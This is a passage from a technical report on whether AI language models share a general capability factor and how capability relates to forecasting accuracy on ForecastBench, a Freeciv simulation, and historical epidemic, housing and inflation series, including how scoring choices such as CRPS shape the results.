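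He also sees a sign of specialisation in the scores that remain after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. Five such sets of scores would correlate at about −0.25 on average even if models faced no trade-offs. Individual pairs may still be informative, such as GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, which correlate at −0.80.

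Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, studied newer models and set the hypotheses before the analysis. The data come from a July 2026 leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, where 96 entries, each a model at one reasoning setting, have scores on all twelve benchmarks. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop runs from −5 to +33 points, so the true drop could be zero or twice the estimate. With one entry per model, the drop was 24 points. Also adjusting for training compute, for the 58 models where it was known, didn't increase the drop, probably because newer models also tend to be larger.

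Parallel analysis found a single factor in Zhu's data both before and after the adjustment. Even so, a single score lost some information useful for prediction. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks in the table. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors had this small advantage with linear prediction methods, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees, which fit the data worse.

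*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also separates scale from other differences between model families. It uses four dimensions of skill and finds that different skills improve with scale at different rates. The families' abilities are still somewhat correlated. Ability on BIG-Bench Hard correlates above 0.5 with ability on competition maths and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

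These adjustments show that the passage of time alone does not create the general factor, but they can't distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. In the deep world, a larger network may give a model more of the single ability, so controlling for size would remove some of the real differences in that ability. In the contingent world, richer developers in any given year can buy better training data for every skill. Their models would then score above the trend on all of them, and a general factor would remain after adjusting for date.

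### Are the tests and the models varied enough?

Factor analysis can also miss abilities. The ADeLe Team, who developed the evaluation method of the same name, point out that it detects only differences between the models in the sample, so an ability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, doesn't show up as a factor. For example, if every current model were equally bad at noticing side effects, their scores could still have one strong factor, but it would not include that ability.

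The team also object that benchmark sets cover too few kinds of task, and that Epoch's is mostly reasoning and maths. Psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests for people, whose abilities have a much more stable structure than those of AI models. The team find it inconsistent to say both that models have one to three abilities and that their skills are jagged. This last objection is weaker, because if a factor explains half of the variance, jagged skills could account for the other half.

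ADeLe starts from 18 predefined abilities, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. A rubric rates how much of each ability a question demands, and a model's profile records how often the model succeeds at each level of demand. Comparing the two predicts whether the model will answer a given question correctly. On kinds of task new to the predictor, it scored between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the model. This score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

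The team tested 15 models from three families, none newer than early 2025. Good predictions also don't show that the 18 abilities are separate. One general ability could raise all of them, and part of the success may come from recognising which questions are hard.

A four-axis version of the ECI also widens the comparison by adding people, from average individuals to committees of experts. It keeps the S-shaped curve but gives every test-taker four abilities, labeled fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering (mostly older benchmarks). Each benchmark draws on the four in its own proportions.

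One number can't rank people and models together, because most people do nearly perfectly on the abstract puzzles and badly on graduate-level science, while many models do the reverse. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people without the relevant training score 22%, worse than guessing among four options. Experts in the field score 81% and the best model 95%. In the August 2026 fit, leading models were probably above every human group on science, while human experts still led on abstract puzzles. Skills that rise together in AI models therefore need not go together in people, which suggests that the link between them depends partly on how developers build and train models. This comparison doesn't show that the four abilities vary independently among models.

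The axes also depend on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without extra constraints, repeated runs of the fit produce different axes. The researchers required experts to be at least as good as ordinary people on every skill, and favored fits in which each new release in a model family is better than the last. This preference builds in some of the shared improvement across skills that the analysis is meant to explain. Even with both constraints, four of the ten runs place the human groups differently. The four-axis version predicts left-out scores far better than a single index does, but part of that gain may come from the human scores, which a single index fits badly.

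### Giving every model the same practice

Changing how models train is a more direct way to test whether the factor is one ability or many trained at the same time than any adjustment to existing scores. In one experiment, researchers trained each of 61 models on the same task-relevant data before testing it on a benchmark, and repeated this for 24 benchmarks. The models' rankings disagreed strongly between benchmarks without the extra training, even when the benchmarks tested similar things, but agreed much better with it.

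*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports the same pattern for two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA. Its method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards, and needs no separate training data. Because the two sets are so similar in subject, this result is weaker evidence about distant skills than the larger experiment.

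This evidence gives some support to both explanations. Uneven training explains much of the disagreement between rankings, as one would expect if developers train skills separately. But models given equal training rank in a similar order across tasks, so some models seem better able to learn whatever they are trained on, though this could again be largely an effect of size. A capable model might therefore be poor at foreseeing side effects before it is trained to do so, but good at it after some training.

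### An unusual benchmark as a test

Epoch proposes looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions and answers were not in the models' training data, then checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability.

A high correlation would be evidence for the deep world, especially among models of similar date and size. In the contingent world, the correlation among such models should start near zero, and scores should jump only for models whose developers begin training them for the task. If abilities overlap as Thomson proposed, the correlation should be intermediate, depending on how much the new task shares with familiar ones.

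If the true correlation among similar models is 0.44, as in the example above, a standard calculation shows that such a study would need about 38 models for an 80% chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero. Even with enough models, a near-zero result would mean little if every model failed almost every question, because their scores would barely differ.

Epoch says that outsiders don't know what developers put in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. It also says that benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention, so the unusual tests people hear about may make general capability look less useful than it is.

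Some candidate tests already exist, such as Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists both among the 59 benchmarks that now feed into the ECI, so anyone using them would first have to recompute the index without them. Otherwise, the correlation would be partly circular. Forecasting avoids contamination more cleanly because the answer to a question about next month doesn't exist when a developer trains the model.

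## Do more capable models forecast events more accurately?

More capable models tend to give better probabilities on yes-or-no questions, but general capability leaves roughly half or more of the differences in accuracy unexplained. On ForecastBench, which uses real events, accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.68 with the ECI, a measure of general capability. In a simulated world where every model gets the same information, the correlation is 0.48.

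### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 questions every two weeks. Bastani and colleagues describe half of them as dataset questions and half as market questions. A program writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with statistics from sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance and ACLED, a database of political violence. One example is whether riots in the Philippines will be more frequent in a certain month than over the previous year, and another is the question about Summer McIntosh's swimming record. Market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people have already put a probability on the event.

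In ForecastBench, a benchmark introduced by Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), a model gives one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years away. The overall score weights the two question types equally.

Models released years apart answer different questions, and some questions are much easier than others. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, estimates that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variance in performance. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For dataset questions, it assumes that

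Brier score of model *i* on question *j* = *a*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ + noise,

where *a*ᵢ is the model's inaccuracy and *d*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, and it finds the values that best fit all the scores together. For market questions, the difficulty is usually the squared error of the market's own price.

Suppose model A has an average Brier score of 0.20 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.24, and model B has 0.15 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.13. Subtracting difficulty gives adjusted scores of −0.04 for A and +0.02 for B. Lower is better, so A is the better forecaster, even though its raw score is worse. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's scoring, reports that adjusted scores in the institute's simulations had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true accuracy, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

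The institute has two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tests models as their developers release them, with a simple prompt, no tools and no market prices. The tournament leaderboard allows web search, extra training and combinations of models, and its prompts include the market price.

### The correlation with the ECI

Lee and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.681 between ForecastBench accuracy and the ECI across 23 models, which means the two rankings share 46% of their variance. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the more capable of two randomly chosen models would be the better forecaster about three times in four. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.37 to 0.85.

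Forecasting seems to follow general capability less closely than most benchmarks do. Its correlation with the ECI is 0.68, which equals the median correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. But the ECI pools dozens of benchmarks, which averages out their peculiarities, so a test should correlate more strongly with the index than with any one benchmark. Suppose that fifteen benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.73, Epoch's overall median. A new test that correlated with each of them at 0.68 would correlate with their average at about 0.79. A correlation of 0.68 with the average would imply only about 0.59 with each benchmark. However, 0.79 is within the margin of error for forecasting's correlation with the ECI, so the difference could be due to chance.

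ForecastBench is not among the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists as inputs to the ECI, though it does appear in Epoch's Benchmarking Hub, a wider collection, with scores copied from the public leaderboard. The 0.68 correlation dates from June 2026, when the index had only 41 inputs according to Epoch AI. Unless Epoch has removed ForecastBench since then, the index didn't include it at that time either, so the correlation isn't partly the result of counting the same scores in both measures.

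The link was about as strong when the benchmark was new. Karger and colleagues tested 17 models and compared their overall Brier scores with their Chatbot Arena ratings. The Pearson correlation was 0.68, with the sign flipped so that a positive value means higher-rated models forecast better. An extra 100 Arena points went with a Brier score about 0.03 lower. The correlation with the logarithm of training compute was 0.67, but judging by the p-value of 0.046, only nine or ten models had compute estimates.

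Arena ratings are a good substitute for the ECI here. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, found a correlation of 0.93 between the two across 53 models. The agreement between the 2024 and 2026 results is therefore some evidence that the pattern is not limited to one set of models. But the most accurate models in the 2024 comparison had access to market prices, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

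Newer models tend to have a higher ECI, but they may also forecast better because their training data is more recent. A model without web search has no information about events after its training data ends. On a benchmark of questions generated from daily news, accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about a fifth over four years as the models' training data aged. ForecastBench reduces this problem for dataset questions by including the current value, such as the latest inflation figure. Karger and colleagues found that giving models recent news articles did not improve their forecasts, which suggests that recent information mattered little, at least for 2024 models and the article search method used.

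The correlation of 0.68 is also across models of very different ability, and it would be weaker among the top models, which are closer in capability. By the formula in the previous section, halving the spread of capability would lower it to about 0.42. Choosing the most capable of this year's leading models is therefore an unreliable way to find the best forecaster among them.

### Correcting for noisy scores

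Luck partly explains why general capability and forecasting scores are not more strongly correlated. A forecasting score depends partly on which unlikely events happened, so two equally good forecasters can get different scores. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between models. Researchers can estimate it by scoring the same models on two different sets of questions and correlating the results.

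Luck adds to the variance of the scores but not to their covariance with anything else, so it always pulls a correlation towards zero. Spearman worked out how to undo this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(*R*₁*R*₂),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. For ForecastBench, a rough guide is the institute's finding, which Dominus reports, that market rankings level off at a stability of 0.8 to 0.9 after about 50 days. The middle of that range is 0.85. The ECI pools many benchmarks and should be more reliable, say 0.95. The corrected correlation is then

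0.68 / √(0.85 × 0.95) ≈ 0.76.

The shared variance rises from 46% to about 57%, so luck of this size accounts for about a fifth of the variance that the ECI did not explain. The rest must come from other factors, such as differences in training or in how models use the information in the prompt.

The corrected correlation depends on the reliabilities, which are uncertain. If ForecastBench's reliability were only 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 0.83. The correction also widens the interval from 0.37–0.85 to about 0.42–0.95. Strictly, the formula is for Pearson correlations, but rank correlations behave similarly when the scores have no extreme outliers.

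The corrected figure estimates how strongly the underlying abilities correlate. The uncorrected 0.68 applies when using only the published scores to guess which model will forecast better.

### What market questions measure

For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, the prompt includes the market price from about ten days before the forecast is due. Prediction markets are usually accurate, so that price is already an excellent answer. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. It repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap between its answer and the price was half a percentage point.

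This was enough to rank GPT-4.5 first among the models in October 2025, ahead of several newer ones. OpenAI's o3 ranked first on dataset questions, which have no price to copy.

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has reported a Brier Index instead of Brier scores. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

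A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

The institute runs its own baseline models twice on the same market questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. In Dominus's analysis of these runs, the median index was 51.5 without prices and 68.1 with them, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.235 and 0.102. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so when the models adjusted the price, their forecasts were typically less accurate than the price itself.

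The same analysis compares 527 tournament entries with the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Murphy's results are similar. A baseline that used only market prices and historical base rates, without a language model, had an overall index of 69.9 on 400 questions. Of the four AI systems compared, only Murphy's own beat this baseline significantly, by 3.4 points.

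Showing models the prices can distort the correlation with capability in either direction. A weak model that copies the price will outrank a strong one that relies on its own reasoning. But stronger models may also be more likely to recognise that the price is the best evidence they have, and this would make them look better at forecasting events than they are. Without prices, the models all score near 50, so the differences between them are mostly luck. They also have no current news in this condition, so a low score may reflect missing information more than poor judgment.

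The baseline leaderboard is therefore the right one for testing whether capability improves forecasting, and its dataset questions are the most informative part. All the models on it get similar prompts, with no market prices to copy and no extra software. Lee and colleagues use these scores when they compare ForecastBench with their simulated world, but they don't specify whether the 0.681 figure is also based on them. If that figure comes from scores that include market prices, the true link between capability and forecasting could be stronger or weaker than it suggests.

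### Better models and better scaffolding

Most competitive AI forecasters surround a language model with scaffolding, which is software that searches for news, breaks a question into parts, and combines several answers. Scaffolding can change accuracy without changing the model. Murphy had models keep a running summary of the evidence along with their current probability. This raised the Brier Index of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.0 points and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash by 2.0, but it didn't help GPT-5.4. Without the summary, the two Gemini models were only 0.1 points apart, so adding it mattered far more than the choice between them.

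The forecasting platform Metaculus separates the two influences by running many bots with the same prompt and different models. It entered 65 such bots in its early 2026 tournament, most of them with the same news service. A bot's score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, compared with the other bots. A bot that leads another by 10 points typically gave the actual outcome about 10% more probability, for example 55% instead of 50%.

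OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points per question. Its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 8.6, almost the same as the older o3. The margins of error are about 3 or 4 points either way, so the order of the leading models could easily be due to luck. This is consistent with the idea that capability predicts forecasting accuracy across generations, but only weakly among the best models at any given time.

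The amount of reasoning made a clearer difference. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. GPT-5.1 scored only 4.6 at its standard setting. This can affect the correlation with the ECI, which uses each model's best result on every benchmark. If a forecasting test runs a model at a lower setting, the correlation pairs scores from two different versions of the model.

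Metaculus has also estimated how much models and scaffolding each contribute to progress. New models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolding beat plain bots using the same models by 5 to 11 points per question, equivalent to about nine months of model progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

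Scaffolding has become more important over time. The best of Metaculus's plain bots finished second of 96 in spring 2025 and 18th of 173 a year later. This may be because stronger models make better use of search and other tools. If so, capability would also improve forecasting indirectly, and the baseline leaderboard does not measure that effect.

Comparisons with people mostly involve these scaffolded systems. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' (people with outstanding forecasting records). The margins of error overlap too much to show that any system is better than the superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, had already objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*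 that the superforecasters answered different questions from the AI systems, and did so in 2024. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for a range of values.

On Metaculus, people and bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a negligible margin. In spring 2025, the professionals won by 20 points. Models and scaffolding both improved in between, so the narrowing gap doesn't show how much capability contributed.

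### Forecasting a strategy game

ForecastBench-Sim removes several of these complications by asking about a world that no model has seen. Lee and colleagues save each game of Freeciv at turn 60 and describe its state in a report of about 300 lines of text and six maps. The model then forecasts what will happen in later turns, which the researchers keep hidden. In one game, a civilisation called Komi has 19 cities at turn 60, and the model has to estimate the probability that Komi will have more than 25 at turn 240. The model has no market prices to copy, and recent knowledge of the real world doesn't help.

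The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions about seven points in the future, from turn 90 to turn 270. The table gives the rank correlation of models' accuracy on these questions with their ECI scores (31 models) and with their accuracy on ForecastBench's dataset questions (30 of the 31).

| Turn | Correlation with ECI | Correlation with ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.634 | 0.630 |
| 120 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
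| 150 | 0.420 | 0.334 |
| 180 | 0.338 | 0.241 |
| 210 | 0.294 | 0.172 |
| 240 | 0.456 | 0.361 |
| 270 | 0.560 | 0.477 |
| All seven | 0.479 | 0.431 |

Capability predicts accuracy for the nearest turn nearly as well as it does on ForecastBench. The correlation then falls to 0.294 at turn 210, which is not significantly different from zero, and rises to 0.560 by the end. Over all seven points, the correlation is 0.479, so capability and accuracy share 23% of their variance, half as much as on ForecastBench. At that correlation, the more capable of two models would forecast better about two times in three.

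The dip comes where the forecasts are worst. Among nine models that Lee and colleagues examine more closely, the average Brier score rises from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.287 at turn 210, then falls to 0.264 at turn 270. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so at turn 210 these models would have done better on average by ignoring the report and doing that. At that distance, a model may get a lower Brier score because it is less overconfident, even if it understands the game no better.

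The dip could also come from chance events in the games. The thousands of questions come from only 11 games, and one war can settle many of them, so a few surprising wars around turn 210 could scramble the ranking of the models. There are also few models, and the 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from about 0.15 to 0.71. Chance could therefore easily produce the difference between 0.48 here and 0.68 on ForecastBench.

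Some of the weaker models may forecast badly partly because they misread the report, and this may account for some of the correlation. Lee and colleagues also ask about facts stated in the report, such as how many cities a civilisation has at turn 60. Across all 31 models, which include old ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on these questions correlates with the ECI at 0.551. The nine models make almost no mistakes on them, so misreading can't explain much of the difference between those nine.

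The correlation between the two forecasting tests gives a rough check for a forecasting skill separate from general capability. If the tests had only capability in common, they should correlate at about 0.48 × 0.68 ≈ 0.33, the product of their correlations with the ECI. They actually correlate at 0.43. For the nearest turn, the expected correlation is 0.43 and the actual one is 0.63. These gaps hint at a skill that helps with short-range forecasts in both settings, but with about 30 models neither gap is statistically significant, and the ForecastBench figure covers a smaller set of models.

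All these figures are for yes-or-no questions. In the same game, Merrill and colleagues found a similar positive correlation between the ECI and accuracy on such questions (0.45 across 27 models), but the correlation was negative when models had to forecast a whole range of values for distant turns.

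## When do more capable models forecast worse?

More capable models tend to forecast worse when a quantity grows faster and faster, that trend may suddenly break, and the score depends on how far off the forecast is. Merrill and colleagues found this in a strategy game, simulated epidemics, and historical data on disease, house prices and inflation. When they scored the same kinds of forecast as answers to yes-or-no questions, the more capable models usually did better. A few very large errors seem to cause much of the more capable models' disadvantage, and the researchers chose most of the historical periods because the trend had broken during them.

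### Scoring a range of values

Merrill and colleagues ask each model for five percentiles of its forecast: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th. A 90th percentile of 200 means that the model gives a 90% chance to an outcome of 200 or less. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole forecast:

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *z*, *y* is the actual outcome, and 1[*z* ≥ *y*] equals 1 if *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. For each *z*, the squared term is the Brier score for whether the outcome will be at most *z*. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every threshold, and lower is better. Unlike a Brier score, which can't exceed 1, the CRPS has no upper limit, because a forecast can be wrong at any number of thresholds. If a model puts all its probability on one number, its CRPS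 is the distance between that number and the outcome.

Pinball loss, or quantile loss, grades one percentile at a time. If *q* is the stated value of percentile τ (0.9 for the 90th), the loss is

τ(*y* − *q*) if the outcome is above *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if it is below.

The CRPS equals twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles. When a model gives only a few percentiles, a weighted sum of their pinball losses approximates the CRPS. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) estimates it this way.

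For a 90th percentile forecast, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by one unit therefore adds 0.1 to the loss if the outcome is lower and subtracts 0.9 if it is higher. These effects balance on average when the outcome is lower nine times out of ten, so honestly reporting the 90th percentile gives the smallest average loss.

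Suppose two models forecast the number of cases in an outbreak, and the outcome is 100. Model A's 90th percentile is 200 and model B's is 2,000, so their losses at that percentile are 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.1 × 1,900 = 190. Their scores differ very little on a yes-or-no question about whether there will be more than 50 cases. If A gives this a 90% chance and B, which forecasts faster growth, gives it 95%, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0025, so B scores slightly better.

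If the outbreak had grown to 1,500 cases, A's loss would have been 0.9 × 1,300 = 1,170, and B's would have been 0.1 × 500 = 50. If 100 and 1,500 were the only possible outcomes, B's 90th percentile would have the lower average loss whenever the chance of 1,500 was above about 14%. But A would rank first on any test that included only outbreaks that ended at 100.

### The strategy game

In the simulated-world benchmark from the previous section, Merrill and colleagues had 28 models forecast six quantities in the game Freeciv, such as a civilisation's treasury and its number of cities. The models' ECIs ranged from 114 to 155. For turn 90, 30 turns after the report the models read, capability had a rank correlation of +0.67 with accuracy measured by CRPS. For turn 270, the furthest horizon, the correlation was −0.42. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the correlation was +0.45.

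The format of the questions doesn't explain the difference. For four of the quantities, the researchers used the five percentiles to calculate the probability each forecast implied for a typical threshold, the median outcome. The Brier scores of these implied answers had a correlation of +0.50 with the ECI, while the CRPS of the same forecasts had a correlation of −0.51.

Four of the six quantities (treasury, territory, population and cities) often fall during a game. Treasuries drop more than 40% from their peak in 91% of cases. At turn 270, these four had negative correlations with capability, while overall score and technologies, which a civilisation can't lose, had positive ones. However, only treasury's correlation of −0.46 was statistically significant, and those for population and cities were close to zero. Leaving out treasury shrank the combined correlation for the four to −0.26,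 which could be due to chance.

The main result, −0.42, has a 95% interval of −0.72 to −0.02. This interval is too narrow because the researchers resampled the models but kept the questions fixed, so it accounts for chance in which models they tested but not in how the games turned out. The 330 questions for turn 270 appear to come from Lee and colleagues' 11 games, so here too a few wars could have shifted the result.

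The pattern does not depend on any single company's models. The correlation stayed negative whichever company the researchers left out. Among OpenAI's ten models alone, the correlation for the four quantities was −0.80. The researchers also sorted the 28 models into 16 groups of closely related models and drew one model at random from each group. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the correlation was negative every time.

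Models with the same capability can still differ a lot in forecasting accuracy. In the closer comparison of nine models by Lee and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 had the best CRPS (0.283) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst (0.590), though both have an ECI of 147. These scores are fractions of a fixed range, such as 2,000 gold for a treasury. The nine models' average score rose from 0.134 at turn 90 to 0.639 at turn 270. Spreading the probability evenly over the range would score 0.333 at worst, as long as the outcome fell inside it, so at turn 270 the models probably did much worse than an uninformed guess. People also found the task hard. In a pilot with ten participants and 24 questions, their averaged forecasts did no better than an even spread.

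### Simulated epidemics

A strategy game is too complex to show which feature of the data causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with the SIR model. This model divides a population of *N* people into *S* susceptible, *I* infected and *R* recovered. Each day, β*SI*/*N* people become infected, where β is the transmission rate, and a fixed share of the infected recover. Cases grow exponentially until an intervention cuts β by 30 to 70%, then peak and decline. The AI models saw the first 60 days as a bare list of numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

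Extending the early trend that far gives impossible case counts. If each infected person initially infects 2.5 others and 15% of the infected recover each day, cases at first grow by about 22% a day. At that rate, cases would multiply by about 3 × 10¹⁸ over 210 days, but the population is at most a million.

More capable models did worse on these epidemics, with a correlation of −0.62. The correlation was +0.61 on control series that grow in a straight line before a similar drop, and +0.70 when the drop was permanent, so a drop alone doesn't cause the reversal. The paper reports the first control inconsistently, giving +0.52 in an appendix and calling the correlation null elsewhere, but none of these results is negative.

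The researchers didn't run a useful control, in which accelerating growth continues. They expected no effect there, but in the worked example the higher forecast scores better when the outbreak reaches 1,500. More capable models might therefore do better when growth lasts and worse when it breaks. If so, the overall effect of capability would depend on how often growth breaks.

### Historical data

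Merrill and colleagues repeated the test on real series, again without telling the models what the numbers represented. The table includes the simulations for comparison, and all its correlations use CRPS as the measure of accuracy.

| Series | Forecast distance | Correlation with ECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeciv, six quantities | 210 turns | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | 30–210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
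| Straight-line growth with a drop | 30–210 days | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12–48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles, US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles, US states, 1928–1962 | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |

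The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had ended in each. They acknowledge that these tests can't show how often models would fail this way in practice. As in the worked example, a sample in which growth always ends favours whichever model forecasts less growth. The 19 housing histories also come close to testing a single event, because they all stop in December 2005, shortly before the same national crash.

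Measles is a fairer test because the data were not selected for severity. They cover every season before the vaccine for which a state's records were good enough, a total of 1,339 series. Each model was given 12 weeks of cases from the late-summer low and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. More capable models did better at two weeks, but the advantage was gone by eight weeks. Three versions of Mistral Large, two of which are the same model under different names, were among the best forecasters, with ECIs of 128 or 129. Without them, the 16-week correlation falls from −0.40 to −0.20 and is no longer significant (this analysis used a slightly smaller set of models than the table).

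Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 on 50 recent American series and +0.22 on historical epidemics, where only seven models had usable results, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Merrill and colleagues had specified beforehand that accelerating growth with a risk of a break would trigger the effect. They attribute the null result to flu epidemics not overshooting enough, which is plausible because a smaller rise leaves less room for huge errors. But flu epidemics also accelerate and then break, so this explanation narrows the original prediction after the fact, and the paper gives no threshold for the overshoot required.

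### What the more capable models do differently

Merrill and colleagues argue that more capable models detect growth more precisely and extrapolate it further, so the upper end of their forecasts is far above the outcome when the growth breaks. The pinball losses from the game support this. The correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile was +0.78 for turn 90 and −0.57 for turn 270, while the correlation at the 10th percentile barely changed.

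As capability increases, the upper part of the forecast moves up while the 10th percentile stays roughly where it was. The paper finds that the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles therefore increases with capability, with a correlation of +0.73 in the game at turn 270. The paper sometimes describes this as greater confidence that growth will continue, but that is hard to accept because a wider range normally indicates less confidence.

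The higher upper end is an improvement by one standard, which is that outcomes should fall below a forecast's 90th percentile 90% of the time. On average across models, only 61% of outcomes fell below it in the game at turn 270. Only 21% did for measles at 16 weeks, so most measles forecasts were too low even at the upper end. The more capable models came closer to 90% in both tests, with correlations of about +0.5.

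The more capable models scored worse on average because the CRPS grows with the size of the error, and an exponential forecast can be too high by several orders of magnitude. The best models' average CRPS for measles was about 400 cases, but for at least three others it was above 100,000. With 1,339 series, a single forecast with a CRPS of 134 million cases would produce such an average. One of the three, DeepSeek-V3, has an ECI of only 137, so these very large errors aren't limited to the most capable models.

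The yes-or-no scores for measles also suggest that extreme forecasts are responsible. More capable models did better at all nine thresholds tested, which ranged from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Since the CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold, most of the reversal must come from thresholds above nearly all actual outcomes.

Other evaluations deliberately limit the influence of such misses. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) follows a benchmark that caps the score on any one forecast at 5. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) combines CRPS values with a geometric mean. Suppose one model has a CRPS of 10 on nine forecasts and 1,000 on the tenth, and another has 20 on all ten. The second model has the better ordinary average (20 against 109), but the first has the better geometric mean (about 16 against 20).

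This choice can reverse real rankings too. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) compared two training methods, and on one dataset the method that was better on most examples had the worse average CRPS. Leaving out the worst 2% of examples put that method slightly ahead. Merrill and colleagues use ordinary averages for their correlations across models, and those correlations might well be weaker with a cap or a geometric mean.

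The forecasts failed differently at the lower end. Lee and colleagues found that about half of treasury outcomes at turns 240 and 270 fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. More capable models did no better. Across the four quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and the share of outcomes below the 10th percentile was +0.01.

### Size and post-training in Llama

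Capability tends to rise with model size and with post-training, the tuning that developers apply after initial training. To separate their effects, Merrill and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each before post-training ("base") and after it ("instruct"). Each version continued 200 lists of numbers, 100 from simulated epidemics and 100 from straight lines, ten times each. The table gives the CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

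| Version | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Epidemics, median | Straight line, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 3,100 | 190 | 6.0 |
| 70B instruct | 1.1 million | 230 | 7.3 |
| 405B base | 67,000 | 680 | 5.8 |
| 405B instruct | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 23,000 | 5.8 |

Greater size and post-training each made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. In the smaller model, post-training made the CRPS more than ten times worse in 41% of the epidemics but hardly changed the median. In the larger model, it did so in 63% of the epidemics and raised the median 34-fold. At 16 days, all four versions had similar medians.

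This is the only test in the paper that changes size and post-training directly, so it is better evidence about causes than the correlations. But it covers only one model family, and a bare list of numbers is an unnatural prompt for a model tuned to follow instructions. The prompt alone can't explain the result, because the larger instruct model handled the straight-line series as well as its base version did. Those series had neither accelerating growth nor a crash, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Meta's post-training also combines several methods, and the experiment doesn't show which one makes the forecasts worse.

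### Telling the models what the numbers are

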